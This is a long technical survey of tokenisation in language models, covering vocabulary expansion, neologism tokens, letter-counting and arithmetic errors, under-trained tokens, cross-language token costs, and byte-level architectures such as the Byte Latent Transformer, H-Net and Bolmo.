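A vocabulary that was fixed during training can still grow afterwards. Engineers add a row to each table for every new token, choose starting values and usually train the model further. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes an expansion from about 65,000 entries to 125,017, in which each new row starts as the average of the rows for the old tokens that spell the same string. The default in Hugging Face's library is cruder. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) explains that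 it draws new rows at random around the average of all existing embeddings, whatever the new token spells.

Another approach uses the words that models rebuild internally. Kaplan and colleagues took the list of numbers for a rebuilt word, converted it into new table rows and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model could then read and write the word as one token, and its predictions of English text got no worse. Mehta and colleagues used a similar method to choose starting values for embeddings in fourteen languages, then trained the embeddings further. For several languages not written in the Latin alphabet, this method scored about 20 points higher than simpler ways of choosing starting values.

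In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemma 3 4B words that no human language has. They added a new token for each word and trained only its embedding. Each word had 2,100 training examples, and each example contained a question, a request for a "[new word] answer" and a reply with a particular quality, such as being flattering or one sentence long.

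Across seven qualities, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and that of the training examples. The model's usual answer had about 43 sentences, and the word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap. The word for long answers closed only 36%.

The model could also explain some of its new words, although its training included no definitions. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new words with the model's own longer descriptions, the descriptions produced 83% of the change on average. One-word synonyms did much worse, but one of them, "lack", did shorten replies. The model had offered it as a synonym for a new word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google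 model. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not understand it this way.

The model can read these new tokens but not write them, because the researchers did not allow it to. A coined word also does not need its own token. A model can spell "doomscrolling" with existing tokens and learn a new word's meaning from context. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt instead of training an embedding, the large Gemini 2.5 Pro picked up the meaning quite well, but the much smaller Gemma did not.

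### Do models invent languages?

Reports that AI systems have invented a language appear every few years. *Verkettete Textualität* (Shoemaker, 2024) discusses three. In 2016, Google announced that a translation system trained on English–Korean and English–Japanese could also translate between Korean and Japanese. Its researchers suggested that the system had an "interlingua", which news reports described as a secret language. In 2017, the press quoted broken English from two Facebook negotiation bots. In 2022, researchers found that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew birds when given the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

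Shoemaker's answer is that such systems join pieces of words together rather than invent anything. A GPT-3 tokeniser, for example, cuts the bird phrase into "A", "pop", "loe", "v", "es", "r", "re", "ait" and "ais". This explains how a system can accept a phrase that it has never seen, but not why the phrase should produce birds rather than something else. It also has little to do with Google's case, which concerned internal representations and not new words. (Shoemaker credits Google researchers with the BPE method of Sennrich and colleagues, who were at the University of Edinburgh. Google's translation system used WordPiece.)

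The any-string proof shows that a model with a fixed vocabulary can still invent words, and "lack" shows that a word can have a meaning for models that it doesn't have for people. But a language also needs rules for combining words and users who communicate with it, and none of the three reports shows both. Google's system had shared internal representations, which no other system used to communicate, and DALL-E 2 had a few odd associations between strings and pictures. The Facebook bots came closest because they exchanged messages, but the published lines were mostly repeated English words.

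## Errors and costs that come from a fixed vocabulary

A model with a fixed vocabulary can write any text, but its tokens obscure the individual characters needed for tasks such as counting letters or adding long numbers. The vocabulary can also contain tokens the model never learned to use, and it can make text in one language take much more computation to process than the same text in another.

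### Changing only the tokeniser

Commercial models differ in training text and size as well as in their tokenisers, so comparing their scores gives only weak evidence about tokenisation. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers, which they took from existing models, including ByT5, which reads raw bytes. Each of the 14 models has about a billion parameters outside its embedding tables and was trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

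The researchers asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. They then altered the questions with typing errors, missing accents, decorative Unicode letters and other changes that leave the meaning intact. For each model, they measured:

relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on originals

| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar errors | Decorative Unicode | Average of all changes |
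|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

XGLM handles decorative letters well because its clean-up rules convert them to plain ones, but this also prevents it from producing them. TokenMonster limits the number of ways the same word can be split, but the model that uses it did worse on the original questions.

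Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than model size does. With Llama's tokeniser, the average drop was 0.26 for the models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 for the model with 7 billion. But all the tokenisers except TokenMonster had drops between 0.22 and 0.27, so going from 1 to 7 billion parameters helped about as much as most changes of tokeniser would.

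*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 14 models on a range of standard tasks. Average scores differed by 4.5 points, and scores on one task ranged from 36% to 82%. Some of this may reflect size, because larger vocabularies need larger tables and the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters. The researchers also tried 29 ways of scoring a tokeniser without training a model, such as how well it compresses text. None of them reliably predicted which models would do better.

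In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) fitted 44 new tokenisers with different algorithms, splitting rules and corpora, and trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with them. The 20 best results were within 0.0069 bits per byte of each other. Retraining the same model with a different random seed typically changed the result by about 0.0011, so the order of tokenisers with close results means little. The choice of tokeniser has larger effects on particular tasks.

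### Counting letters

GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the first piece as "str", but then the word would have four r's.) To count the r's, the model must have learned that these tokens contain none, one and two, and must then add those numbers. Models learn much of their tokens' spelling, but a model can learn that "berry" contains an r without learning that it contains two.

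*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involve letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main problem is counting rather than tokenisation. But tokenisation could also explain this pattern, since a model that misses the double r inside the token "berry" would make the same mistakes.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same text split into different tokens, without retraining it. In one task, the model had to count how often the most common letter appeared in strings of 5 to 10 characters that are normally single tokens. Splitting the strings into characters raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. Combining letters into one token therefore explains some of the errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when every letter had its own token. The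 experiment may understate the benefit of splitting, because the model had not trained on text split this way. On CUTE, a set of other spelling tasks, splitting the input into characters lowered the model's score from 68.0 to 52.7.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters how many letters a string contains. Accuracy was 97.7% for English words of one token but 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length alone may explain part of this decline. But random strings with the same range of lengths were easier. Tokenisers cut these strings into pieces of about 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English words. Losing count inside long tokens would explain why the random strings were easier, whereas length and familiarity do not.

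Spelling the word out first helps because each letter then becomes a separate token that the model can read back. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly when users first asked them to list the letters in "strawberry" and then to count the r's in the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, answered correctly without this step but took about 22 seconds. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy on the words with the most tokens from 46.2% to 75%.

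Reasoning does not always help. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) shows a model's reasoning that correctly places the r's in a word at positions 3, 8 and 9, then repeatedly returns to a count of two before settling on three. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less accurately with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

Small models are still poor at counting letters in words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word. The most advanced models could answer the "strawberry" question by November 2025, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* shows that small variations, such as adding an extra r to the word, still misled some of them. It also presents evidence that developers had trained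 recent models on the original question, so that question is now a poor test.

A model that can spell a word out can therefore count its letters, though doing so takes extra tokens and time. Letter counting is also a weak indicator of other abilities. Lopardo and colleagues found only weak links between spelling tests and general performance, apart from one strong correlation on a Farsi test with just 40 questions.

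### Adding long numbers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, but people group them from the right. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) illustrates why this matters with the sum 8,302,080 + 3,529,456.

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

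Take the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, with digits grouped in threes. With grouping from the right, each token in the answer is the sum of the tokens in the same position in the two numbers: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. With grouping from the left, the first tokens add up to 830 + 352 = 1,182, but the first token of the answer is 118. The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens cover different decimal places from theirs.

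Singh and Strouse put commas in the numbers to make the tokeniser group digits from the right. On 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain did not depend on commas looking familiar. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help.

When the answer had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right with digits grouped from the left. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong. When the model first rewrote the problem with commas, it did almost as well as when the question already had them.

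The effect also appears in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model. When Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits in 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This gain was much larger than the seven points from splitting words into letters.

Developers have responded by splitting numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while gpt-oss and newer Llama models have tokens of up to three digits. For its model Trinity Large, Arcee chose groups of three digits, counting from the right. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the first version of this rule took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits, so the developers now first cut such strings into runs of at most 510 characters.

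It is less clear whether large digit tokens cause more trouble when a model reads them or when it writes them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, and varied the two sides separately. These are the accuracies of the best versions, in per cent:

| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
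|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6 | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that output tokenisation matters most, because a model that writes "578" as one token must work out all three digits at once. The accuracies do not show this, since using single-digit tokens for either the input or the output removes most of the errors. The training curves support their view better, because models with the same kind of output learned in similar ways. The models' internal states just before they answered also support it. The researchers could read all three digits from these states in models that write the number as one token, but only the first digit to be written in the others.

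Tokenisation does not explain every mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, where grouping them from the left or the right gives the same tokens. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned the two numbers, they were usually off by three places, while Google's Gemini and Gemma models were usually off by one.

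But most of Claude's errors were wrong carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10. These looked like independent slips. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and 20 columns, that is 82%, however the tokeniser groups the digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most errors of both kinds when it could run code. Its few remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

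Current models have largely overcome the problem when they can reason at length. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested them on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open models solved between 149 and 199, mostly because they ran out of their 32,768-token allowance on the longer problems.

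Mohsenvand also built a system that solved all 220 using a model with 0.8 billion parameters. By itself, the model solved at most 23. In the system, the model reads a picture of one column at a time and writes a digit and a carry, while an ordinary program moves it along the sum. There are only 2,446 possible views, so Mohsenvand could check every one and prove that the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length.

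### Tokens that the model barely learned

GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. The string was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but rare in the text it used to train its models. In 2023, Rumbelow and mwatkins found many such tokens. Singh and Strouse describe the models' responses to them as highly unpredictable and often comical.

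Prediction errors correct a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the training text, so the embedding of a token that never appears stays essentially random. Its output embedding does change, but only in ways that make the token less likely, because it is never the right answer. The model therefore receives noise when a user types the token, and almost never writes it.

These rows look different from those of well-trained tokens, so researchers can search for them without access to the training text. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automatic method that looks for suspicious rows in a model's tables and then tests the candidates with prompts.

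Such tokens are direct evidence that the algorithm chooses individual vocabulary entries. One of GPT-2's 50,257 entries is the name of a Reddit user, which no engineer would have chosen. The algorithm added it because it was frequent in a corpus. The entry had a number and a fixed sequence of bytes, but the model had learned almost nothing about it, so being in the vocabulary does not by itself give a token a meaning.

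Reusing vocabularies can create the same mismatch. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 build on a list that OpenAI fitted to its own corpus, so they inherit strings that were common there, whether or not their own training text contains them. The *TokSuite* models that use BLOOM's and XGLM's vocabularies are a more extreme case. Those vocabularies were designed for many languages, but the models trained on only five, so a large share of the entries must have been rare or absent in the training text. Even so, both models had an average drop of 0.22, and only TokenMonster had a smaller one. Unused entries probably waste space in the tables more than they harm the processing of ordinary text.

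When a token such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" is rare in the training text, software could avoid the resulting errors by splitting the string into smaller pieces that appeared often in training. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models still perform well on unusual splits. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when they split the input at random, although models without chat training often produced nonsense. Developers can also avoid the problem by fitting the vocabulary to the model's own training text, or by removing entries that rarely appear in it.

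### Unequal costs across languages

The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. There are two reasons, which multiply:

tokens in language L / tokens in English = (bytes in L / bytes in English) × (bytes per token in English / bytes per token in L)

The number of bytes in a text depends on UTF-8 and the language itself. The average number of bytes per token depends mostly on the corpus used to fit the tokeniser and on the splitting rules. If a translation takes 2.5 times as many bytes as the English original, and its tokens average 2 bytes instead of 4, it needs five times as many tokens. A user who pays per token then pays five times as much, the model can take in only a fifth as much text at once, and writing an answer takes about five times as many steps.

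Two teams, led by Petrov and Ahia, documented these inequalities in 2023. Meister notes that some researchers now call them a "token tax" on languages with little training data.

Better vocabularies have reduced the gap. Unlike GPT-2's splitting rules, GPT-4o's do not break up Hindi words at every vowel sign. The vocabulary that Arimbur and colleagues fitted to about 200 languages needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in most of them, though it needs more in English.

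Meister measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n languages, where c_i is the average number of tokens per sentence in language i and μ is the mean of these costs:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |c_i − c_j| / (2n²μ)

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal token counts are across languages. It is 0 if the same sentence takes the same number of tokens in every language, and 0.25 if it takes 10 tokens in one language and 30 in another. A version of BPE that gives more vocabulary entries to languages with less data reached 0.017 across 31 languages, the lowest value in the study.

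The model with this more equal tokeniser did slightly worse on text mixed like its training data, which was mostly English. It scored 0.7255 bits per byte, while one of the better models scored 0.7127, about 2% lower. The better model's tokeniser was built from a corpus of only English and five other languages, although the model trained on 30 languages besides English. But when all 31 languages counted equally, this narrower tokeniser made predictions worse. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that the more equal vocabulary contains many entries for languages that are rare in the training text, so the model gets little practice with them, which would be a milder form of the "SolidGoldMagikarp" problem.

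In languages the models had trained on, tokenisers that split words into more pieces tended to have slightly higher loss, by about 0.018 bits per byte for each standard deviation increase in splitting. On a test set of 215 languages, most of which the models had never trained on, more splitting went with lower loss. Meister's explanation is that a narrow vocabulary breaks unfamiliar text into very short pieces, for which the model spreads its probability widely, whereas a broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that look like words from a language the model knows, which leads to confident wrong predictions.

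In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, typing errors and similar noise also did more harm outside English, causing an average drop of 0.21 in the other four languages and 0.15 in English. In one of their examples, the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) is in the wrong place, and Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits the phrase into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which obscures both words. ByT5 has no fitted vocabulary, but its drops were still 0.18 and 0.14. Its gap of 0.04 is most of the average gap of 0.06, so a better vocabulary alone would probably not close the gap between English and the other languages.

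## Models that learn their own segmentation

A model can do without a fitted vocabulary by reading and writing single bytes, as ByT5 does, but this takes a lot of computation. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained two standard networks on the same text with the same amount of computation per byte. The one that read GPT-2's tokens averaged 53.3% on seven tests, compared with 44.1% for the one that read bytes. Because bytes make longer sequences, the byte-level model had to be smaller to stay within the same computation, with 210 million parameters against the token model's 760 million. Another byte-level version used about twice the computation and still averaged 44.3%.

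Several newer designs read bytes but group them into chunks inside the network, so that the largest part of the network runs only once per chunk. To compete with models that use tokens, these designs have to provide whatever makes a vocabulary learned from data effective.

### Why fitted vocabularies work so well

In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) tested seven possible explanations for those benefits. They added the effects of tokenisation one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. In most experiments, they kept each effect for the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps, then trained the model on plain bytes.

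One of the largest effects came from reading more text. Llama 3's tokens averaged 4.75 bytes in this English corpus, so a token model processes several times as much text as a byte-level model for the same computation. To imitate this, the researchers cut the text into blocks of four bytes, added up the four embeddings in each block and had the model predict the first byte of the next block. In 50,000 steps, the model read about 210 billion bytes instead of 52 billion. Soon after it returned to single bytes, it predicted text clearly better than the ordinary byte-level model did.

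The positions of the token boundaries also helped. In one version, the input marked which bytes start a Llama 3 token, and in another, which bytes end one. End marks lowered the loss more, but partly because they reveal information about the next byte. The tokeniser places them after reading later bytes, and a space can only come directly after the end of a token, so a byte without an end mark is never followed by a space. Start marks reveal nothing about later bytes but still lowered the loss. Of the two models, only the one trained with start marks kept an advantage when the researchers removed the marks for testing.

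The other explanations accounted for little. Adding 71 million input parameters, about as many as a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens would need, lowered the loss slightly. Calculating the loss per token instead of per byte made almost no difference, and training the model to predict whole tokens made it worse.

Gigant and colleagues tested each effect separately and only on English, where tokens often match meaningful parts of words. Within those limits, a fitted vocabulary seems to work well because it shortens the text and because its boundaries are informative. A network that can find good boundaries itself could get both benefits without a fixed list of tokens.

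### Byte Latent Transformer: a new chunk where prediction is hard

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new chunk wherever the next byte is hard to predict. When a model answers "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the remaining letters are easy once it has written the "M", so using a large network to predict them adds little.

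A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters estimates the difficulty. From the preceding bytes, it gives each possible value v of byte i a probability p(v). The entropy of these probabilities, here in bits, measures how uncertain the prediction is:

H_i = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

If H_i is above a threshold θ, byte i starts a new chunk, which Pagnoni and colleagues call a patch. If eight first letters are equally likely in the Mozart example, the entropy is 3 bits. If "o" then has a 90% probability after "M" and "a" has 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, "M" starts a chunk and "o" joins it.

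One of the paper's examples is a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin". Both "G" and the "e" after it are above the threshold, so "G" is a chunk by itself and the next chunk runs from "e" to the end of the name. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh, describes the general pattern, in which predictable endings become part of long chunks while the beginnings of words and rare characters get their own chunks.

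The whole model works as follows:

1. The small model marks the boundaries before the main model processes the text.
2. An encoder with few layers turns each byte into a list of numbers. It also adds embeddings for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at that position.
3. An attention step combines the bytes of each chunk into one longer list.
4. A large network, which does most of the computation, processes one list per chunk.
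5. A small decoder uses the result to predict the following bytes one by one, with 256 values to choose from.

There is no list of permitted chunks, so any string can be one, and the same word can be split differently in different sentences. But the segmentation isn't learned jointly with the main model, because the small model trains separately and the main model's errors cannot move the boundaries. The small model's parameters are fitted and then frozen, like a BPE merge list, although it can use much more context.

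Using entropy to divide text also causes a problem that BPE does not have. In repetitive text, such as a series of multiple-choice questions, the chunks keep getting longer because almost everything becomes predictable. For their largest model, Pagnoni and colleagues therefore cleared the small model's context at every line break. They also changed the rule so that a chunk starts where the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.

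The researchers compared that model, which had 8 billion parameters, with one that used Llama 3's tokeniser and was trained on the same 4.5 trillion bytes with the same amount of computation. The byte-level model averaged 61.1 on seven tests and the token model 60.0. The byte-level model scored higher on four of the tests, with the largest gain on the programming test HumanEval (35.4 against 31.1). However, the researchers lowered the byte-level model's threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for testing, which improved its scores but produced more chunks, so the large network ran more often.

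The differences were bigger on tasks that depend on individual characters. On CUTE, the set of spelling tasks mentioned earlier, the byte-level model scored 54.1 and the token model 27.5. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, scored only 20.0. In translation, the byte-level model did better than the token model from Bengali into English (12.7 against 4.7) but worse from English into Vietnamese (23.7 against 28.4).

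Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, compared with 3.7 for Llama 2, but this required an embedding table four times as large. The Byte Latent Transformer can lengthen its chunks just by raising the threshold. With chunks averaging 8 bytes, a model with 6.6 billion parameters needs as much computation per byte to run as a token model with 3.9 billion. The larger model performed worse early in training but overtook the token model after about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the amount of text considered optimal for the token model's training compute.

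### H-Net: boundaries that training can move

H-Net, the design of Hwang and colleagues, has no separate model for finding boundaries. It learns them together with everything else:

1. The encoder, four layers of a type called Mamba-2, reads the bytes from left to right while keeping a running summary. For each byte t it produces a list of numbers, x_t.
2. A component called the router compares neighbouring lists and places a boundary where they differ enough.
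3. The network keeps the lists at the boundaries and discards the others.
4. The main network, a standard Transformer, processes the shortened sequence.
5. The network copies each result to every byte position up to the next boundary, and adds the encoder's lists back in to restore the detail.
6. The decoder, again four small layers, predicts the next byte at each position.

For the comparison in step 2, the router multiplies each list by two tables of learned numbers, which gives q_t = W_q x_t and k_t = W_k x_t. The boundary score is:

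p_t = ½ × (1 − (q_t · k_{t−1}) / (‖q_t‖ ‖k_{t−1}‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the router places a boundary wherever it is at least 0.5. The first byte always counts as a boundary. With invented cosines for the text "the cat " (including the final space), the result might be:

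| Byte | Cosine | Score p_t | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | (first byte) | 1.00 | yes |
| h | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |
| e | 0.9 | 0.05 | no |
| space | −0.6 | 0.80 | yes |
| c | 0.4 | 0.30 | no |
| a | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |
| t | 0.9 | 0.05 | no |
| space | −0.8 | 0.90 | yes |

Three of the eight lists go on to the main network. The encoder reads from left to right, so the list at each space can summarise the word that has just ended.

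The difficulty is in training. Networks learn through many small adjustments, but a boundary is either there or not, so a small adjustment usually changes nothing. Hwang and colleagues solve this by blending the main network's results before expanding them. If z_j is the result for chunk j and P_j is the score at its boundary, the decoder receives:

z̄_j = P_j z_j + (1 − P_j) z̄_{j−1}

At the first space in the example, the blend is 80% new result and 20% previous result. If a larger share of the new result would have improved the predictions, training raises the score by making the lists on either side of the boundary less alike. If a larger share of the previous result would have helped, training lowers the score, and below 0.5 the boundary disappears. Without the blending, the number of boundaries fluctuated severely during training and the model's predictions became much worse.

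Nothing so far prevents the network from making every byte a boundary, which would cancel the saving in computation. The designers therefore choose a target of N bytes per chunk and add a penalty for missing it:

L_ratio = N/(N − 1) × ((N − 1) F G + (1 − F)(1 − G))

Here F is the share of bytes that are boundaries and G is the average score. If both equal 1/N, the penalty is 1. In the example, F is 0.375 and G is 0.41, so with N = 6 the penalty is 1.37. This pushes the network towards fewer boundaries.

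The target is loose. With N = 6, the trained models averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per chunk, close to the 4.6 bytes of GPT-2's tokens. The small penalty for missing the target could explain this. If F and G are equal, chunks of 4.8 bytes give a penalty of 1.0125, compared with 1 at the target, and the penalty is multiplied by 0.03 before it is added to the total loss. The miss therefore adds less than 0.0004 to the loss, which even a slight improvement in prediction would outweigh.

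The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones. A two-stage model with targets of three bytes per chunk and three chunks per larger chunk, or 9 bytes per larger chunk, averaged about 7.

### How well H-Nets perform

Hwang and colleagues trained their larger models on 100 billion GPT-2 tokens' worth of text, using nearly the same computation per byte for each. One version of H-Net replaced the router with a hand-written rule that started a new chunk after spaces and similar characters.

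| Division of the text | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokens | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| Rule for spaces | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| Learned, one stage | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| Learned, two stages | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The two-stage model performed best, overtaking the token model after only 30 billion bytes of training text. But the one-stage model, which most directly replaces a tokeniser, barely beat the token model on bits per byte and did slightly worse than the model that used the rule for spaces. On English, much of the improvement seems to come from the arrangement of small and large networks and from the second stage, and less from learning where the boundaries go. GPT-2's vocabulary is also small by current standards, so the token model was not the strongest possible baseline.

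Chinese is a better test of learned boundaries because it has no spaces between words. On Chinese text, the two-stage model reached 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for Llama 3's tokens and 0.748 for the rule. On a Chinese test of pronoun references, it answered 66.3% of questions correctly, compared with 59.9% for Llama 3's tokens and 62.9% for the rule. On computer code, the learned boundaries and the rule both reached 0.316 bits per byte, clearly better than the 0.338 for Llama 3's tokens.

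The researchers also trained H-Nets on human DNA, which has no obvious words. The H-Nets needed about 3.6 times less data to match models that read one base pair at a time, but they had roughly twice as many parameters.

Cartesia, a company that develops speech systems, has since claimed much larger gains. Two of the three H-Net authors worked there when they published the design. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, an October 2026 article on Cartesia's website, describes two sets of results. In the first, Cartesia trained token models and one-stage H-Nets at several sizes under controlled conditions, and the H-Nets used computation up to 3 to 5 times more efficiently. Cartesia attributes this gain purely to learned tokenisation. The gain would be far larger than the one-stage model's in 2025, and Cartesia says it has significantly improved the design since then.

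In the second result, a two-stage H-Net used a tenth of the computation and a tenth of the data to match an open Transformer with 3 billion parameters. This compares Cartesia's own training run with an existing model, so the tenfold difference may also reflect better training text or methods, or the second stage. The controlled runs showed a smaller gain but are stronger evidence about segmentation itself.

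### What the learned chunks look like

Hwang and colleagues plotted the boundaries their models placed in English text. The one-stage model placed them mostly at spaces, although it had no built-in rule for doing so. When the spaces were removed, it often still separated the words. In the two-stage model, the first stage also placed boundaries at the first few letters of words, after which the rest is usually easy to predict. The second stage grouped words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as".

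Vemula and Krishnamurthy trained tiny H-Nets, with about 3 million parameters, on 18 languages and compared the models' boundaries with those between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's boundaries that are correct with the share of correct boundaries that the model finds. For "reaping", the correct split, "reap" + "ing", scores 1. "Re" + "ap" + "ing" scores 0.67 because it adds a wrong boundary to the right one, and "rea" + "ping" scores 0.

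H-Nets scored below 0.1 in every language. The subword segmental language model scored from 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. Like Unigram, it considers every permitted way to cut a word, but a neural network calculates the probabilities and learns to predict text at the same time. It generally matched morphemes better than BPE, though Unigram did better still in some languages.

During training, this second model changed its split of "reaping" from "rea" + "ping" at step 2,200 to "reap" + "ing" at step 2,950. In Tamil, it split one example word correctly at step 450 but had settled on a wrong split by step 7,150. The model is trained to predict text, so training can replace a grammatical boundary with one that predicts better.

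The second model also could not form chunks that were longer than five characters or crossed word boundaries, and it needed a list of the 10,000 most frequent words before training. H-Nets could form chunks of several words, and placing boundaries at spaces does not raise a score that measures only boundaries inside words. The low scores therefore show that H-Nets can shorten text without relying on morphemes, but they don't show that a larger H-Net would learn less about word structure. A token model can likewise use "ungsinstitu" in a correct translation.

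### Bolmo: converting a token model to bytes

Despite such results, the leading language models still used tokens at the end of 2025. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is mainly because developers keep improving the training text and methods for token models, and repeating that work for a byte-level model would be very expensive. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore convert two finished token models, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B, into byte-level models.

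The converted model, Bolmo, keeps the large network of the original and replaces the parts around it:

1. Each byte gets an embedding. The model adds the original embedding of the longest token that ends at that byte, so at the last letter of " great" it can add everything the old model had stored for that token.
2. A single small layer mixes in information from earlier bytes.
3. A boundary predictor decides after which bytes a chunk ends.
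4. The list of numbers at the last byte of each chunk goes into the original large network.
5. The model adds the result back to the individual bytes, and four small layers predict the next byte and whether the current chunk should end.

The boundary predictor in step 3 can use the next byte to decide whether a token ends. Minixhofer and colleagues show why this is needed with the texts "Hello Wor!" and "Hello World!". A tokeniser ends a token after "Wor" in the first but not in the second, although the texts are identical up to that point. A predictor that uses no later bytes, like the router in an H-Net, cannot reproduce such boundaries. The next byte is already available when Bolmo reads a prompt, but it does not exist yet when Bolmo generates text, so the decoder then chooses the boundaries as part of its output.

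In the first stage of training, the new parts learn to reproduce the behaviour of the token model. In the second, the whole network trains together. Training used text equivalent to 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what developers typically use to train such a model from scratch. The larger Bolmo has about 330 million (4.5%) more parameters than its source model, and the smaller one has about 10 million fewer.

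Bolmo 7B was much better than Olmo 3 at tasks involving characters and somewhat better on average at programming. On other tests, it scored close to Olmo 3. In science and mathematics, it scored 16.5 points higher than a Byte Latent Transformer with 7 billion parameters. That gap is weak evidence about which model's way of forming chunks is better, because Bolmo inherited most of its knowledge from Olmo 3, which is newer than the Byte Latent Transformer and probably better trained.

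LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced in October that *Nature* had since published the method. According to LMU Munich, byte-level models were not yet a practical alternative to token models.

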